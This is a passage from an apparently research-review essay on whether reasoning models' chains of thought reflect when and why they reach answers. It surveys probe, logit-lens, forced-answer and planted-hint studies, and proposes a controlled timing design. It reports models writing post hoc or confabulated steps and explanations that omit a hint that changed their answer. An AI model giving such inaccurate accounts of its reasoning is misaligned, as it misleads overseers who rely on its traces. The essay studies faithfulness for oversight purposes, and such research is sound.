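In one of the paper's examples, an inflection in the text accompanied a change in the probe's answer. DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a short line of code in Python 3. The probe first favoured the option that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model went through the options. At step 38 the text turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another option. A researcher who had stopped the trace at 90 percent confidence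 would therefore have recorded the wrong answer. By contrast, on a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90 percent confident before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

### Which comes first?

In the paper's most direct timing test, Boppana and colleagues examine whether internal changes come before or after inflections. They define a belief shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the probe's top answer from one step to the next. They check whether an inflection is more likely in the ten steps after a shift than in windows without a shift, and then whether a shift is more likely after an inflection.

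On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 questioned its earlier reasoning about twice as often after a belief shift, but belief shifts were no more common after such questioning. This is what one would expect if the model's belief changed before it wrote about the change. The pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond.

The paper's main text and appendix differ on the results for GPT-OSS. According to the main text, inflections tend to come before belief shifts on both sets of questions. In the appendix, however, reconsiderations on MMLU followed 59 percent of shifts and occurred in 35 percent of windows without a shift, so shifts tended to come first, as in DeepSeek-R1. On GPQA-Diamond, inflections were less likely after a shift. The results also changed substantially with the size of the window and the threshold for a shift. Boppana and colleagues conclude that no consistent order emerges, which is the strongest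 conclusion their evidence supports.

The comparison also appears to mix differences between traces with differences within them. Hard questions produce more belief shifts and more inflections, so the two would tend to occur near each other even if neither affected the other's timing. But difficulty alone would make each more likely after the other, and in DeepSeek-R1 the effect ran in only one direction. A better design would average the probe's confidence around each "wait", as EEG researchers average recordings around an event, and compare it with the average around randomly chosen points in the same trace. It would also need readings within paragraphs, because a model could change its answer and write about the change in the same paragraph.

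### Checking whether the answer is on the page

Li and colleagues use the two checks mentioned earlier instead of a text monitor. They test whether the text already contains the correct answer and whether the logit lens gives that answer a probability above 0.3. For example, in a ten-step trace, the lens probability might pass 0.3 at step 3, while the text first states the answer at step 8.

| Steps | Lens above 0.3 | Answer written | Do the checks agree? |
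|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3–7 | Yes | No | No |
| 8–10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The checks agree on five of the ten steps, so the agreement score is 5/10. The timing gap is 8 − 3 = 5 steps. The agreement score can change even when the timing gap stays the same. In a 50-step trace, the same five-step gap would give a score of 45/50, or 90 percent.

The average agreement of 61.9 percent therefore doesn't measure how far the lens leads the text on average. On MMLU-Pro the average gap was negative, meaning the answer appeared in the text before the lens detected it. This can't be the true order, because a model has to favour a word at the moment it writes it. Either the lens missed the answer, or the text check counted the correct option when the model was only listing the choices.

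One of the paper's examples shows how the lens can miss an answer. Qwen2.5-14B had to find the minimum of an expression and derived a lower bound of 16 in its second step. The lens gave 16 a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, which begins "Therefore, the minimum value is". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect the model's readiness to state the answer more than its knowledge of the solution.

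Li and colleagues also compared the lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another run so that the model can put its contents into words. The methods agreed on about three quarters of steps, and in nearly all the remaining cases only Patchscopes found the answer. They therefore call the lens conservative. This is true for early answers, which the lens tends to detect too late, but after the written reasoning has stated the answer, every miss adds a false mismatch between the text and the internal computation.

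### Five kinds of mismatch

Li and colleagues sort the disagreements into five overlapping types, with about 168,000 detections in all.

| Type | Rule | Share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | The checks disagree and the lens reading barely changes from one step to the next | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The lens reading jumps, with no change in whether the answer is written | 19.9% |
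| Contradictory states | The lens confidently disagrees with the text check | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | A run of disagreement ends without a written correction | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The lens passes the threshold at least two steps before the text states the answer | 1.4% |

They interpret the first row as the main finding. In their account, a model usually reaches its answer and then keeps writing plausible steps. In the ten-step example, any step from 4 to 7 would count as confabulated if the lens reading stayed nearly constant at that step.

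The rule is much broader than this interpretation because it doesn't require a high lens reading. If the text already contains the answer and the reading stays near zero, the step still counts as confabulated. According to the paper's appendix, about 85 percent of the confabulated steps occurred in traces that did not meet the rule for premature convergence, so in most cases the measurements don't show that the answer had formed two or more steps before the model wrote it.

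Li and colleagues checked 1,704 confabulated steps in more detail. The lens reading averaged 0.85, so these steps probably followed an early answer, but they are less than two percent of the total. Li and colleagues also stress that the model's answer never changed during any of these steps, but this is almost guaranteed because the rule selects steps where the reading stays flat.

Training seems to change the mix of types. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the share of confabulated steps fell from 58 to 37 percent, and the share of contradictory states rose from 7 to 29 percent. Average agreement fell by about 11 percentage points, but by only one point when MMLU-Pro, which had a suspiciously large change, was excluded.

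### The correct answer or the model's own?

Both of Li and colleagues' checks look for the correct answer, whatever answer the model gives. If a model asked for 17 × 6 + 5 settles on 117 before writing any reasoning and then writes a chain to justify it, neither check ever finds the correct answer, 107, so the trace gets a perfect agreement score even though it is entirely post hoc. A model that reaches 117 through the steps it writes gets the same score.

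The choice can also create mismatches that have little to do with the model's decision. In another of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B answered a physics question whose correct answer was B. The lens gave B a probability of at least 0.89 throughout, but the written calculation produced a speed that matched none of the options. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had the correct answer internally while its written reasoning reached a different one. But the model may simply have favored the letter B, which would produce the same lens reading.

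Tracking the correct answer is convenient because the researcher knows it in advance, and it makes little difference when the model is right. But the model's errors are often the most interesting cases for a study of faithfulness. *Reasoning Theater* trains its probe on the model's own final choice, and *When Does a Language Model Commit?* also uses the answer the model eventually writes. Repeating Li and colleagues' analysis with the model's own answers would show how many of the mismatches remain.

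### Removing the answer and replacing the text

To find out whether the lens detects something the model uses, Li and colleagues removed the answer from the hidden state. If h is the hidden state and d is the direction that the output layer associates with the answer's token, with length 1, then:

new h = h − α × (h · d) × d

With α = 1, this removes the direction completely. The researchers also tried 3, 5 and 10, and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. They counted how often the model's answer switched between right and wrong. The highest rate was 55 percent, for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on ProsQA, a set of problems that require finding a route through a network of made-up categories. On GPQA-Diamond, the rate never exceeded 10 percent.

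An α of 10 goes far beyond removing the answer and leaves nine times the original amount pointing the opposite way. In some runs the model's output collapsed into repeated fragments of a word, so general damage caused some of the changed answers. The 55 percent is also only 11 of 20 problems. Because d is the direction for producing a particular word, interfering with it should make that word harder to write even if the model had not settled on it early. Equally large pushes in random directions, like those Cox and colleagues used, would help separate these effects.

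The experiments on the text are more informative. Replacing a confabulated step with text from another trace lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing a nearby or random step in the same trace lowered it by about 2 points. Confabulated steps therefore matter less than others, but the difference is small because the models could do without almost any single step. PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, was an exception, with a loss of nearly 9 points.

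Li and colleagues also cut traces at a confabulated step and forced the model to answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, but only 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away, which is the fairer comparison. The advantage over a nearby cut was 8 points on logical deduction, but there was none on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond. So confabulated steps were no more dispensable than nearby steps on problems that need extended calculation.

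### Does reasoning help most where it is least faithful?

Li and colleagues report that agreement tends to be lower where written reasoning improves accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 model-benchmark pairs. They describe a possible conflict between usefulness and oversight, in which people would learn least from the traces that improve accuracy most.

The correlation depends on ProsQA. Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Models almost never solved ProsQA problems directly but solved more than 94 percent of them with a chain of thought, and their agreement scores were below 0.35. Li and colleagues regard this as the clearest case of the conflict rather than an outlier to discard.

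But in one ProsQA trace, the lens gave the answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, even though models could hardly ever solve such problems without writing out the reasoning. The answers are invented words that share fragments, such as "impus" and "wumpus", so a high probability for one token may not identify a particular answer. Until someone rules this out, the link between low agreement and useful reasoning is weak evidence for a general conflict.

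### The same problems in eleven languages

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, combine a text check with forced answering. They used three of the smaller DeepSeek models on school-level mathematics problems in 11 languages, and on translated problems from the AIME competition. They cut each trace at regular intervals, forced an answer and checked whether the correct answer was already in the text. Their score is the share of problems that a model answers correctly before its text contains the answer, averaged over the cuts:

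score = average of a(r) × (1 − g(r))

Here a(r) is the accuracy when the model has seen a fraction r of the trace, and g(r) is the share of those correct answers that the text already contained. Accounting for g(r) removes the main ambiguity in work on the commitment boundary, where an answer may seem settled only because the model has just written it.

| 32-billion-parameter model | English | Chinese | Swahili | Telugu |
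|---|---|---|---|---|
| School problems | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| AIME problems | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On school problems in English, the model could often give the answer before it appeared in the trace, but on the competition problems it almost never could. Liu and colleagues conclude that this ability is stronger in languages with more training data. However, the score combines how often the model is right with when it writes the answer down. In Swahili, the model gave fewer correct answers when cut off, but its traces did not reveal the answer sooner. About 79 percent of the correct forced answers in Swahili came before the text contained the answer, compared with about 71 percent in English.

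The logit lens showed the correct answer rising through the layers in a similar way in every language, and hidden states in languages such as German and Chinese closely resembled those for the same problems in English. The models may therefore work through a problem internally in much the same way in each language, but less successfully in those they know less well.

Some early answers may have come from memory, since the school problems have been public for years. Liu and colleagues took the problems that a model could solve without a reasoning trace and changed one number in each. In English, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts on 32 percent of the altered problems. When it could reason first, it still did so on 20 percent, partly because some of the changes had left the answer the same. Memory seems to explain some of the early answers,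 but probably a minority.

The training method also affected the timing. Nemotron-32B, which Liu and colleagues describe as trained with reinforcement learning, was more accurate than the other models when its trace was cut off, but it scored only 0.11 on the English school problems. It often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its trace and used the rest to check it.

### Answers that appear only at the last step

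Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe models as short-sighted in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*. They trained a small network to predict the final answer from a single hidden state, and applied it throughout traces from 12 tasks. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the same tasks to reason as directly as possible.

The clearest result comes from a task called Parity, in which models must decide whether a chosen digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models count through the sequence in writing. The table shows the probability that the reader assigned to the correct answer near the end of the count. Guessing would give 0.50.

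| Model | Two digits left | One digit left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Specially trained 7B model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

When one digit was still left to count, the reader found no sign of the answer. That digit was in the prompt, so the model could have looked ahead, but it apparently didn't. In another task, where the model has to decide whether two points in a network are connected, the answer became readable only after the written reasoning had traced a complete path or loop. Both results are what we would expect if the model works out its answer while writing.

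On general knowledge questions, by contrast, the reader's accuracy rose sharply near the start of the trace, both on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Xu and colleagues regard this early signal as a vague impression rather than a worked-out answer, because on almost every task it was less accurate than Qwen3-32B's direct answers without reasoning. The comparison also shows that the model could get more from the question than the reader could find in any one hidden state.

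For some questions, the early signal was reliable enough for the model to skip its reasoning. When the reader was very confident within the first five tokens, Xu and colleagues switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning and had it answer directly. They did this for 16 percent of CommonsenseQA questions, 12 percent of MMLU questions and no Parity problems. Average accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

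Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the text of the trace. Accuracy declined quickly beyond the next couple of tokens, except on tasks with repetitive traces such as Parity. Early hidden states could also predict the length of a Parity trace, but that depends mainly on the length of the sequence, which is given in the prompt. Length predictions were poor on most other tasks. So even where a model's early hidden states contain some information about the answer, there is little sign that the model has planned the steps it will write.

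### Why the studies seem to disagree

*Reasoning Theater* is known for reporting that answers exist long before the text reveals them, and Xu and colleagues for reporting that they appear at the last moment. The results conflict much less when they are separated by task.

| Study | Method | Answer available early | Answer available late |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning Theater* | Probe over all tokens so far, and forced answers | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
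| Liu and colleagues | Forced answers | School mathematics | AIME |
| Xu and colleagues | Reader of one hidden state | MMLU, CommonsenseQA | Parity, connected points |

Within each row, only the questions change, so the choice of method can't explain the differences. In all three studies, the answer appears early when the model can recall or quickly recognise it, and late when the model has to combine many steps. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Internal Planning in Language Models* without training a probe to predict answers. They compress groups of hidden states into a small set of codes and measure how much information the code for the prompt shares with the code for later text. This shared information extended further ahead when the task required it, and was concentrated near the next token when the task depended mainly on local grammar.

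The method accounts for much of the remaining difference, especially on MMLU. In DeepSeek-R1, combining information from many tokens raised accuracy from 32 to 88 percent. A single hidden state may therefore predict an answer poorly even when the whole set of hidden states predicts it well. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that readers of single states can also mistake an option the model is about to name for the answer it will choose.

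The type of model matters too. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (2026) found that one diffusion model's answer stopped changing while 89 to 98 percent of the space for its reasoning was still blank. However, diffusion models don't have to write from left to right.

A better probe would probably not find an early answer on Parity, because models that had to solve the problems without writing did no better than chance. Li and colleagues' ProsQA result is the one that doesn't fit this pattern. ProsQA and Xu and colleagues' connected-points task both require a search through a network, and models fail at both without written reasoning. Yet Li and colleagues' lens found the answer near the start of the trace, while Xu and colleagues' reader found it only after the search was complete. Forcing models to answer after each step of the ProsQA traces could help explain the difference. If they still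 failed after the first few steps, they could not yet use the answer the lens had found.

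## Early signals that are not decisions

When a model weighs several options in its chain of thought, it names some that it later rejects. Just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it, so a probe that seems to have found the model's answer may have found only the next word. Han and colleagues test for this with a control called emission-controlled dual-target probing. At the token before the model names a wrong candidate, they train one probe to predict the next name and another of the same design to predict the final answer. If the model is about to write "Birch" and will eventually answer "Cedar", the first probe should output Birch and the second Cedar.

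### The next name and the final answer

The main experiment used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once and in the same role, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7 percent of them after writing out its reasoning. Han and colleagues kept only correct responses and took the first wrong candidate the model named before naming the right one. The table gives each probe's accuracy, with chance accuracy in brackets.

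| Model and task | Next name | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

The guessing rate is higher for the next name because that name is always wrong, so a probe that has learned only to rule out the right candidate has one fewer to choose from. The researchers subtract the guessing rates before comparing the two probes:

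emission gap = (next-name accuracy − guessing) − (final-answer accuracy − guessing)

The gap is about 70 percentage points for Qwen on DecisionDepth and 57 for Llama. The logical deduction result is weaker evidence because it comes from a set that includes positions after the model had named the answer. The researchers used this larger set because only 61 responses named a wrong candidate first.

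These probes read the last layer, which has to produce the next token, so a high score for the next name is expected. But in Qwen, probes at layer 20 of 32 already scored 90.6 percent on the next name, while still scoring near chance on the final answer. Probes at layer 16 could read neither.

Han and colleagues also aligned the probe's readings to the token where the conclusion first states the answer. The probe's accuracy in reading the final answer was 18.2 percent sixteen tokens before that point, which is chance, 39.3 percent four tokens before, 85.7 percent one token before, and 38.9 percent two tokens after. The answer was easy to read only when the model was about to write it. A one-token lead is the least we would ordinarily expect, so these readings are consistent with a model that works out the answer as it writes.

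This doesn't show that earlier studies mistook names for decisions. The final-answer probe stayed near chance for the wrong candidates, so it did not misclassify them as the final answer. The two signals are confused only when the next name is also the final answer, so the control matters most for readings taken close to a mention of that answer.

### Would the probe have noticed an answer?

A probe may score near chance because it is insensitive. To check this, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to each hidden state at known strengths and retrained the probe. In Qwen, the probe's accuracy for the final answer was 97.5 percent at full strength, 31.7 percent at a tenth and 24.9 percent at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1 percent with no added signal. If the model held its answer in this form, the signal was probably weaker than a thirtieth of full strength.

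The planted signal can't rule out that the model may hold its answer in some other form. On logical deduction, the probe also missed the signal when it was planted at a tenth of full strength, so a near-chance reading on that task is much weaker evidence that the answer is absent.

### A task where the final answer dominates

The result reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode on MMLU exam questions, using the kind of attention probe that *Reasoning Theater* introduced. Across 467 questions, at positions where the next option letter differed from the final answer, the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 23 percentage points and the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63.

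The probe could read the model's final answer before the model had mentioned any option, scoring 40 points above the baseline. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80 percent of the time and the correct one 12 percent of the time, so it wasn't just detecting the best option. Upcoming option names therefore can't explain the early answers on these questions, which supports the MMLU findings in *Reasoning Theater*.

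The two leads are hard to compare in size because the final answer stays fixed throughout a trace while the next letter keeps changing. The cause of the reversal is also uncertain, since the model, task, positions and probe all changed together. In an exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B showed the same order on MMLU at one of two layers. The same model can apparently show both patterns, which suggests that the task or the probe caused the reversal. The earlier results on recall questions make the task the more likely cause.

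Han and colleagues tried to settle this by using the attention probe on DecisionDepth, but the probes for the next name did not train properly and they reported no accuracies. They point out that a probe's failure to learn is not evidence that the information is missing.

### Interventions that failed their own checks

Han and colleagues then tried to steer the model along the direction their probe had learned. They first checked whether the method could change an answer at the point where the model writes it, which should be easy. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

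In an exploratory follow-up, the researchers replaced the whole hidden state before one name with the state from before another name in the same response. The model then wrote the other name 70 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases. This is expected if the model was only discussing these candidates, but the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as no effect.

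In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict, after the first step of a small model's chain, whether the chain would end in an error. The probe reached an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the words of that step. None of four attempts to use this signal improved the model's answers much, so they concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Such an early signal need not be a decision, because a hidden state can indicate that a problem is going badly before the model has any answer. But one of their patches reduced accuracy from 65 percent to zero, and an intervention that breaks the model can't show whether the model uses the signal.

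In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets, such as one whose first line ends in "fright" and whose second might end in "night". At the line break, probes could predict the coming rhyme in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 63 percent of samples at the best layer, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. The same replacement at the word "fright" did change the rhyme in those two models, so the method can work on them. They seem to get the rhyme from the first rhyming word when they need it, rather than from the information the probe finds at the line break.

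### Answers that come and go during written addition

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, by Niall Dalton, compares probes with the model's own answers on the same kind of problem. It follows Olmo-3-7B through three training stages: imitating good responses, learning from preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on answers that software can check. The models added numbers of two, four or six digits, so Dalton knew every carry in advance.

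The table gives average probe accuracy for the fully trained version. The baseline always guesses the most common value.

| What the probe reads | Baseline | End of the prompt | Two thirds through the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry into a column | 57.3% | 73.8% | 60.8% |
| Carry out of a column | 54.8% | 72.7% | 57.1% |
| Digit of the answer | 25.2% | 22.7% | 20.6% |

A probe can decode carries at the end of the prompt, but only barely during the chain of thought. Even at the end of the prompt, the probe may be detecting copied digits rather than a computed carry. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering in random directions.

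Dalton also used forced answering on 100 two- and four-digit problems, giving each version part or all of a chain that version had written.

| Version | No reasoning | Two thirds of the chain | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 99% | 19% | 89% |
| Fully trained | 98% | 17% | 95% |

The models could answer nearly every problem immediately, mostly failed when interrupted partway through the chain of thought, and could answer correctly again by the end. Dalton does not think the models lost the answer midway. Stopping a chain at "write down 4, carry 1" pulls the forced answer towards a partial result, even if the hidden states still contain enough information to produce the whole sum.

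An early right answer also did little to keep the model from following bad reasoning. On ten problems that both versions could solve without reasoning, the version from the first stage had written a chain that led to a wrong answer. After reading that chain, the first-stage version gave the wrong answer all ten times and the fully trained version seven times. The models may have copied some of these answers, as in Garcia's experiments, if the chains stated the wrong sum before they ended.

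On four- and six-digit problems, Dalton looked for the point after which every forced answer was correct. Halfway through the chain, at most 18.8 percent of runs had reached it, depending on which version wrote the chain and which read it. At most 44.4 percent had reached it after 80 percent of the chain, and between 40 and 84.4 percent by the end. This measure may place commitment later than it occurs. If the interruption causes even one wrong forced answer, the measured point has to come after that answer. A model that settles on a wrong sum never counts as committed.

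### Readable, preferred and settled

These results separate three properties that a phrase like "the model already has its answer" runs together:

- An answer is readable if a probe can recover it from the hidden states with accuracy above a stated baseline.
- It is preferred if the model would give it now, in place of the alternatives.
- It is settled if the model would keep it through the rest of the reasoning, even when that reasoning points to another answer.

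Probes can fail to detect an answer that the model would already give if it had to respond immediately. Olmo-3 could give most short sums immediately, but the probes could not recover their digits at the end of the prompt. This may be because the probes had fewer than 200 training problems, or because the model can do some of the addition while it writes the digits. An answer can also be predictable even when the model would not give it without the reasoning. Cox and colleagues could predict Gemma 2 9B's answers about sports well, but replacing the reasoning with dots changed about half of them.

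A model may also prefer an answer before it has settled on one. The models' answers about anachronisms mostly stayed the same with the dots but often changed after a contrary chain of thought. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* found that a settled answer can also be wrong.

Commitment time captures only part of what "settled" means, because the observed run may have contained no reason for the model to change its answer. A probe or a forced answer can't replace testing whether contrary reasoning would change it.

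### A timing study that would meet the objections

No published study appears to combine all the controls that these results make necessary. A study could do this with problems like 17 × 6 + 5, in a model that writes each number as a single token. Each step below guards against a particular mistake.

1. Use known intermediate values, and time each of them as well as the final answer. Otherwise a researcher who finds 107 early might mistake a late but accurate account for an invention. The set should include problems that reach the same answer by different steps. For example, 13 × 8 + 3 is also 107, but its product is 104. A probe for the answer that really depends on the product would tend to treat the two problems differently.

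2. Train a probe for a second target, the next number the model will write, at every position. Just before the chain states the product, the next number is 102 and the final answer is 107. This prevents the researcher from taking preparation to write a number for a decision about the answer. Forced answering needs a similar check, with any sentence that states the answer removed. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), removing such sentences made little or no difference, but Garcia's smaller models often copied them, so the check is worth repeating for each model.

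3. Compare the probes with baselines that see only the text. If the wording of a problem makes the answer easy to guess, a successful probe does not show that the model has already decided, which is why Mendi and Bent used such a baseline. The choice of baseline matters. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, predicted whether long chains would end in a correct answer. Their hidden-state probe had an AUC of 0.81, but a classifier that used eleven simple features of the text, such as the length of sentences, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

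The text determines the hidden states, so a powerful enough text model could predict anything a probe can. A more useful baseline is a simple classifier that receives the same digits and any other number that gives the target away. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode the path a model had not chosen and found that knowing the chosen path could reveal the other by elimination. Similarly, in arithmetic, a probe that can read 107 and 5 can get 102 by subtraction, even if the model never computed it.

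4. Include prompts that differ in a single token, as Merin did. They guard against concluding that a number is absent because a probe missed it and, with a suitable baseline, against taking copies of 17 and 6 for their product.

5. Fix the onset threshold before looking at the results. With 32 layers and 20 positions there are 640 probes. If each had a 1 percent chance of passing the threshold by luck, about six would pass, and the earliest of them would look like the moment the answer formed. The researcher can require several successive positions to pass, and can choose the layer on separate data, as Mendi and Bent did. Chance itself also needs care. Sion first assumed that a guesser would get both problems in a matched pair right 25 percent of the time, but simulations showed that some ways of guessing reach 50 percent.

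A fixed threshold will sometimes seem arbitrary. Subhnil and colleagues required a classifier to beat its baseline by 0.05, and one classifier passed in the larger model with a margin of 0.055 but failed in the smaller one with 0.049. Fixing the threshold in advance is still better than choosing it afterwards, when the researcher could set it low enough for either result to pass.

6. Align the readings twice, once on the end of the prompt and once on the token that states the number. Looking back from the written number alone, as in Libet-type data, can make random drift look like preparation. Looking forward from the prompt alone can blur a sudden change into a gradual one, because chains differ in length. The researcher could also ask for a sentence of introduction on half the problems. If the model computes 102 when it reads the question, the formation time should stay where it was relative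 to the prompt. If it computes 102 in order to write it, the formation time should move back with the written number.

Readings taken before the text first mentions an answer are worth analyzing separately, as *The belief-action gap in language model agents* did for an agent's choice of move. Before the text first named a move as part of the decision, the average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 to 0.92 over the reasoning. The model was therefore not just repeating a choice it had already written, although the analysis still works backward from the known outcome.

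7. Intervene in one time window and leave every later hidden state to the model. Otherwise, as with Cox and colleagues' steering, a later state's effect could pass for an early one's. Here, the researcher could replace the hidden states at the end of the prompt with those from 17 × 8 + 5, leaving the question's own tokens alone. If the model still writes 102 and 107, it probably went back to the 6 in the question, and it would be wrong to conclude that an early number was in use because a probe could read it.

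If the answer changes, the researcher should repeat the replacement while holding the written steps fixed as originally written. If the answer still changes, the early state affects it without going through the text, whereas a change that occurs only when the model can rewrite its steps depends on the text. Both versions need a positive control, such as making the same replacement just before the model writes 102, which should make it write 136. If the control fails, as Han and colleagues' check did, finding no effect elsewhere is not evidence that the model didn't use the early state.

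## Timing compared with tests for omitted causes

Most evidence that chains of thought can be unfaithful comes from experiments that don't involve timing. Researchers know that something influenced the answer and check whether the text mentions it. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 6 + 5 and adds that a professor thinks the answer is 117. If a model that normally answers 107 now writes "17 times 6 is 112. Adding 5 gives 117", the professor's remark changed the answer but does not appear in the chain.

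### Planting a hint

The researchers run each question twice, once without the hint and once with it. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint very probably caused the change, and they then check whether the chain of thought includes the hint as a reason for the answer. They exclude questions where the answer stayed the same, because they can't tell whether the hint had any effect on those.

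Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this design well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always the same option. Models followed the pattern on new questions and explained their answers without mentioning it. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Models without reasoning training tend to admit it less often, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025). In three small models without reasoning training, Zaman and Srivastava found that at least 80 percent of the chains left out the hint that had changed the answer.

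These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them, so a single figure means little without the details of the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran the test on models from several developers and scored the same chains in two ways. A Claude Sonnet judge classified 69.7 percent of the chains as acknowledging the hint, while an automated pipeline based partly on keywords classified 82.6 percent that way. The study's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost double the one Chen and colleagues reported, although the questions and hints also differed.

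### Contradictions on ordinary questions

A planted hint is artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden influences on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of comparisons such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

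- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Over all questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least five points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses, usually citing the hemispheres they are in. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 responses, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

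Arcuschin and colleagues found that the share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget to 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini. They divide by all pairs, including the great majority where the model showed no contradiction, so these figures can't be compared with Chen and colleagues' rates, which cover only the cases where a hint had changed the answer.

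Another, less worrying explanation for the contradictions is that rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls. Among the eight models with enough cases to analyse, the typical model changed only its facts in about half of the unfaithful pairs. In about 18 percent, it kept the facts and changed its argument, which differences in recall can't explain.

To test whether the bias exists before the reasoning, Arcuschin and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B to predict how often the model answers yes to a given type of question. On topics left out of the training, the best probe accounted for 67 percent of the variation, though this figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from many combinations of layer and position. The probe read the hidden state at a colon, and the only colon in the printed prompt comes after the topic and before the question.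 If the probe read the state there, the model had not yet processed what it was supposed to compare. The probe would then have detected a general leaning on that topic, which may well shape the answer later but can't be an early answer.

### Two tests, four outcomes

A hint test checks whether the text mentions a known cause of the answer, and a timing test checks whether the answer formed before the text. The table shows how the two tests can give different results on a multiple-choice question that includes a note saying a professor thinks the answer is B. In every cell, the model answers B because of the note.

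| | The text admits the hint | The text hides the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer forms during the writing** | The model compares the options, finds them close, writes that the professor's view tips the balance, and settles on B. | The model compares the options, but the note makes it judge each point slightly in B's favour. It settles on B at the end and never mentions the professor. |
| **The answer forms before the writing** | The model settles on B at once, then writes that it is following the professor. | The model settles on B at once, then writes a scientific argument for B. |

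A timing test would raise suspicion about the bottom row, and a hint test about the right-hand column, so they agree in two cells and disagree in the lower left and upper right. In the lower left, the chain comes late but reports the cause correctly, like the accurate post hoc accounts discussed earlier. In the upper right, the chain keeps pace with the computation but omits what drove it. *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning* warned in 2023 that reasoning can be both post hoc and faithful, or neither.

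The upper right cell may be common. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that models write down intermediate conclusions because later steps need them, but have no computational need to repeat a typical hint, which is already in the prompt. The hint can influence one sentence after another without appearing in any of them.

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether chains that hide a hint still carry its influence. They separated two routes from the hint to the answer:

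direct effect = P(hinted answer | question with hint, original chain) − P(hinted answer | original question, original chain)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original question, chain written with hint) − P(hinted answer | original question, original chain)

The indirect effect measures how the model's answer changes when it reads a chain written under the hint's influence but doesn't see the hint itself. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect was reliably above zero for every model and task. The direct effect, which bypasses the chain, was usually larger than the indirect effect when a metadata tag gave the answer, and smaller when the hint was subtler: black squares marking the correct option in the examples and the suggested option in the question. Zaman and Srivastava infer that an explicit answer encourages rationalisation, whereas a subtle hint influences the answer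 through the reasoning.

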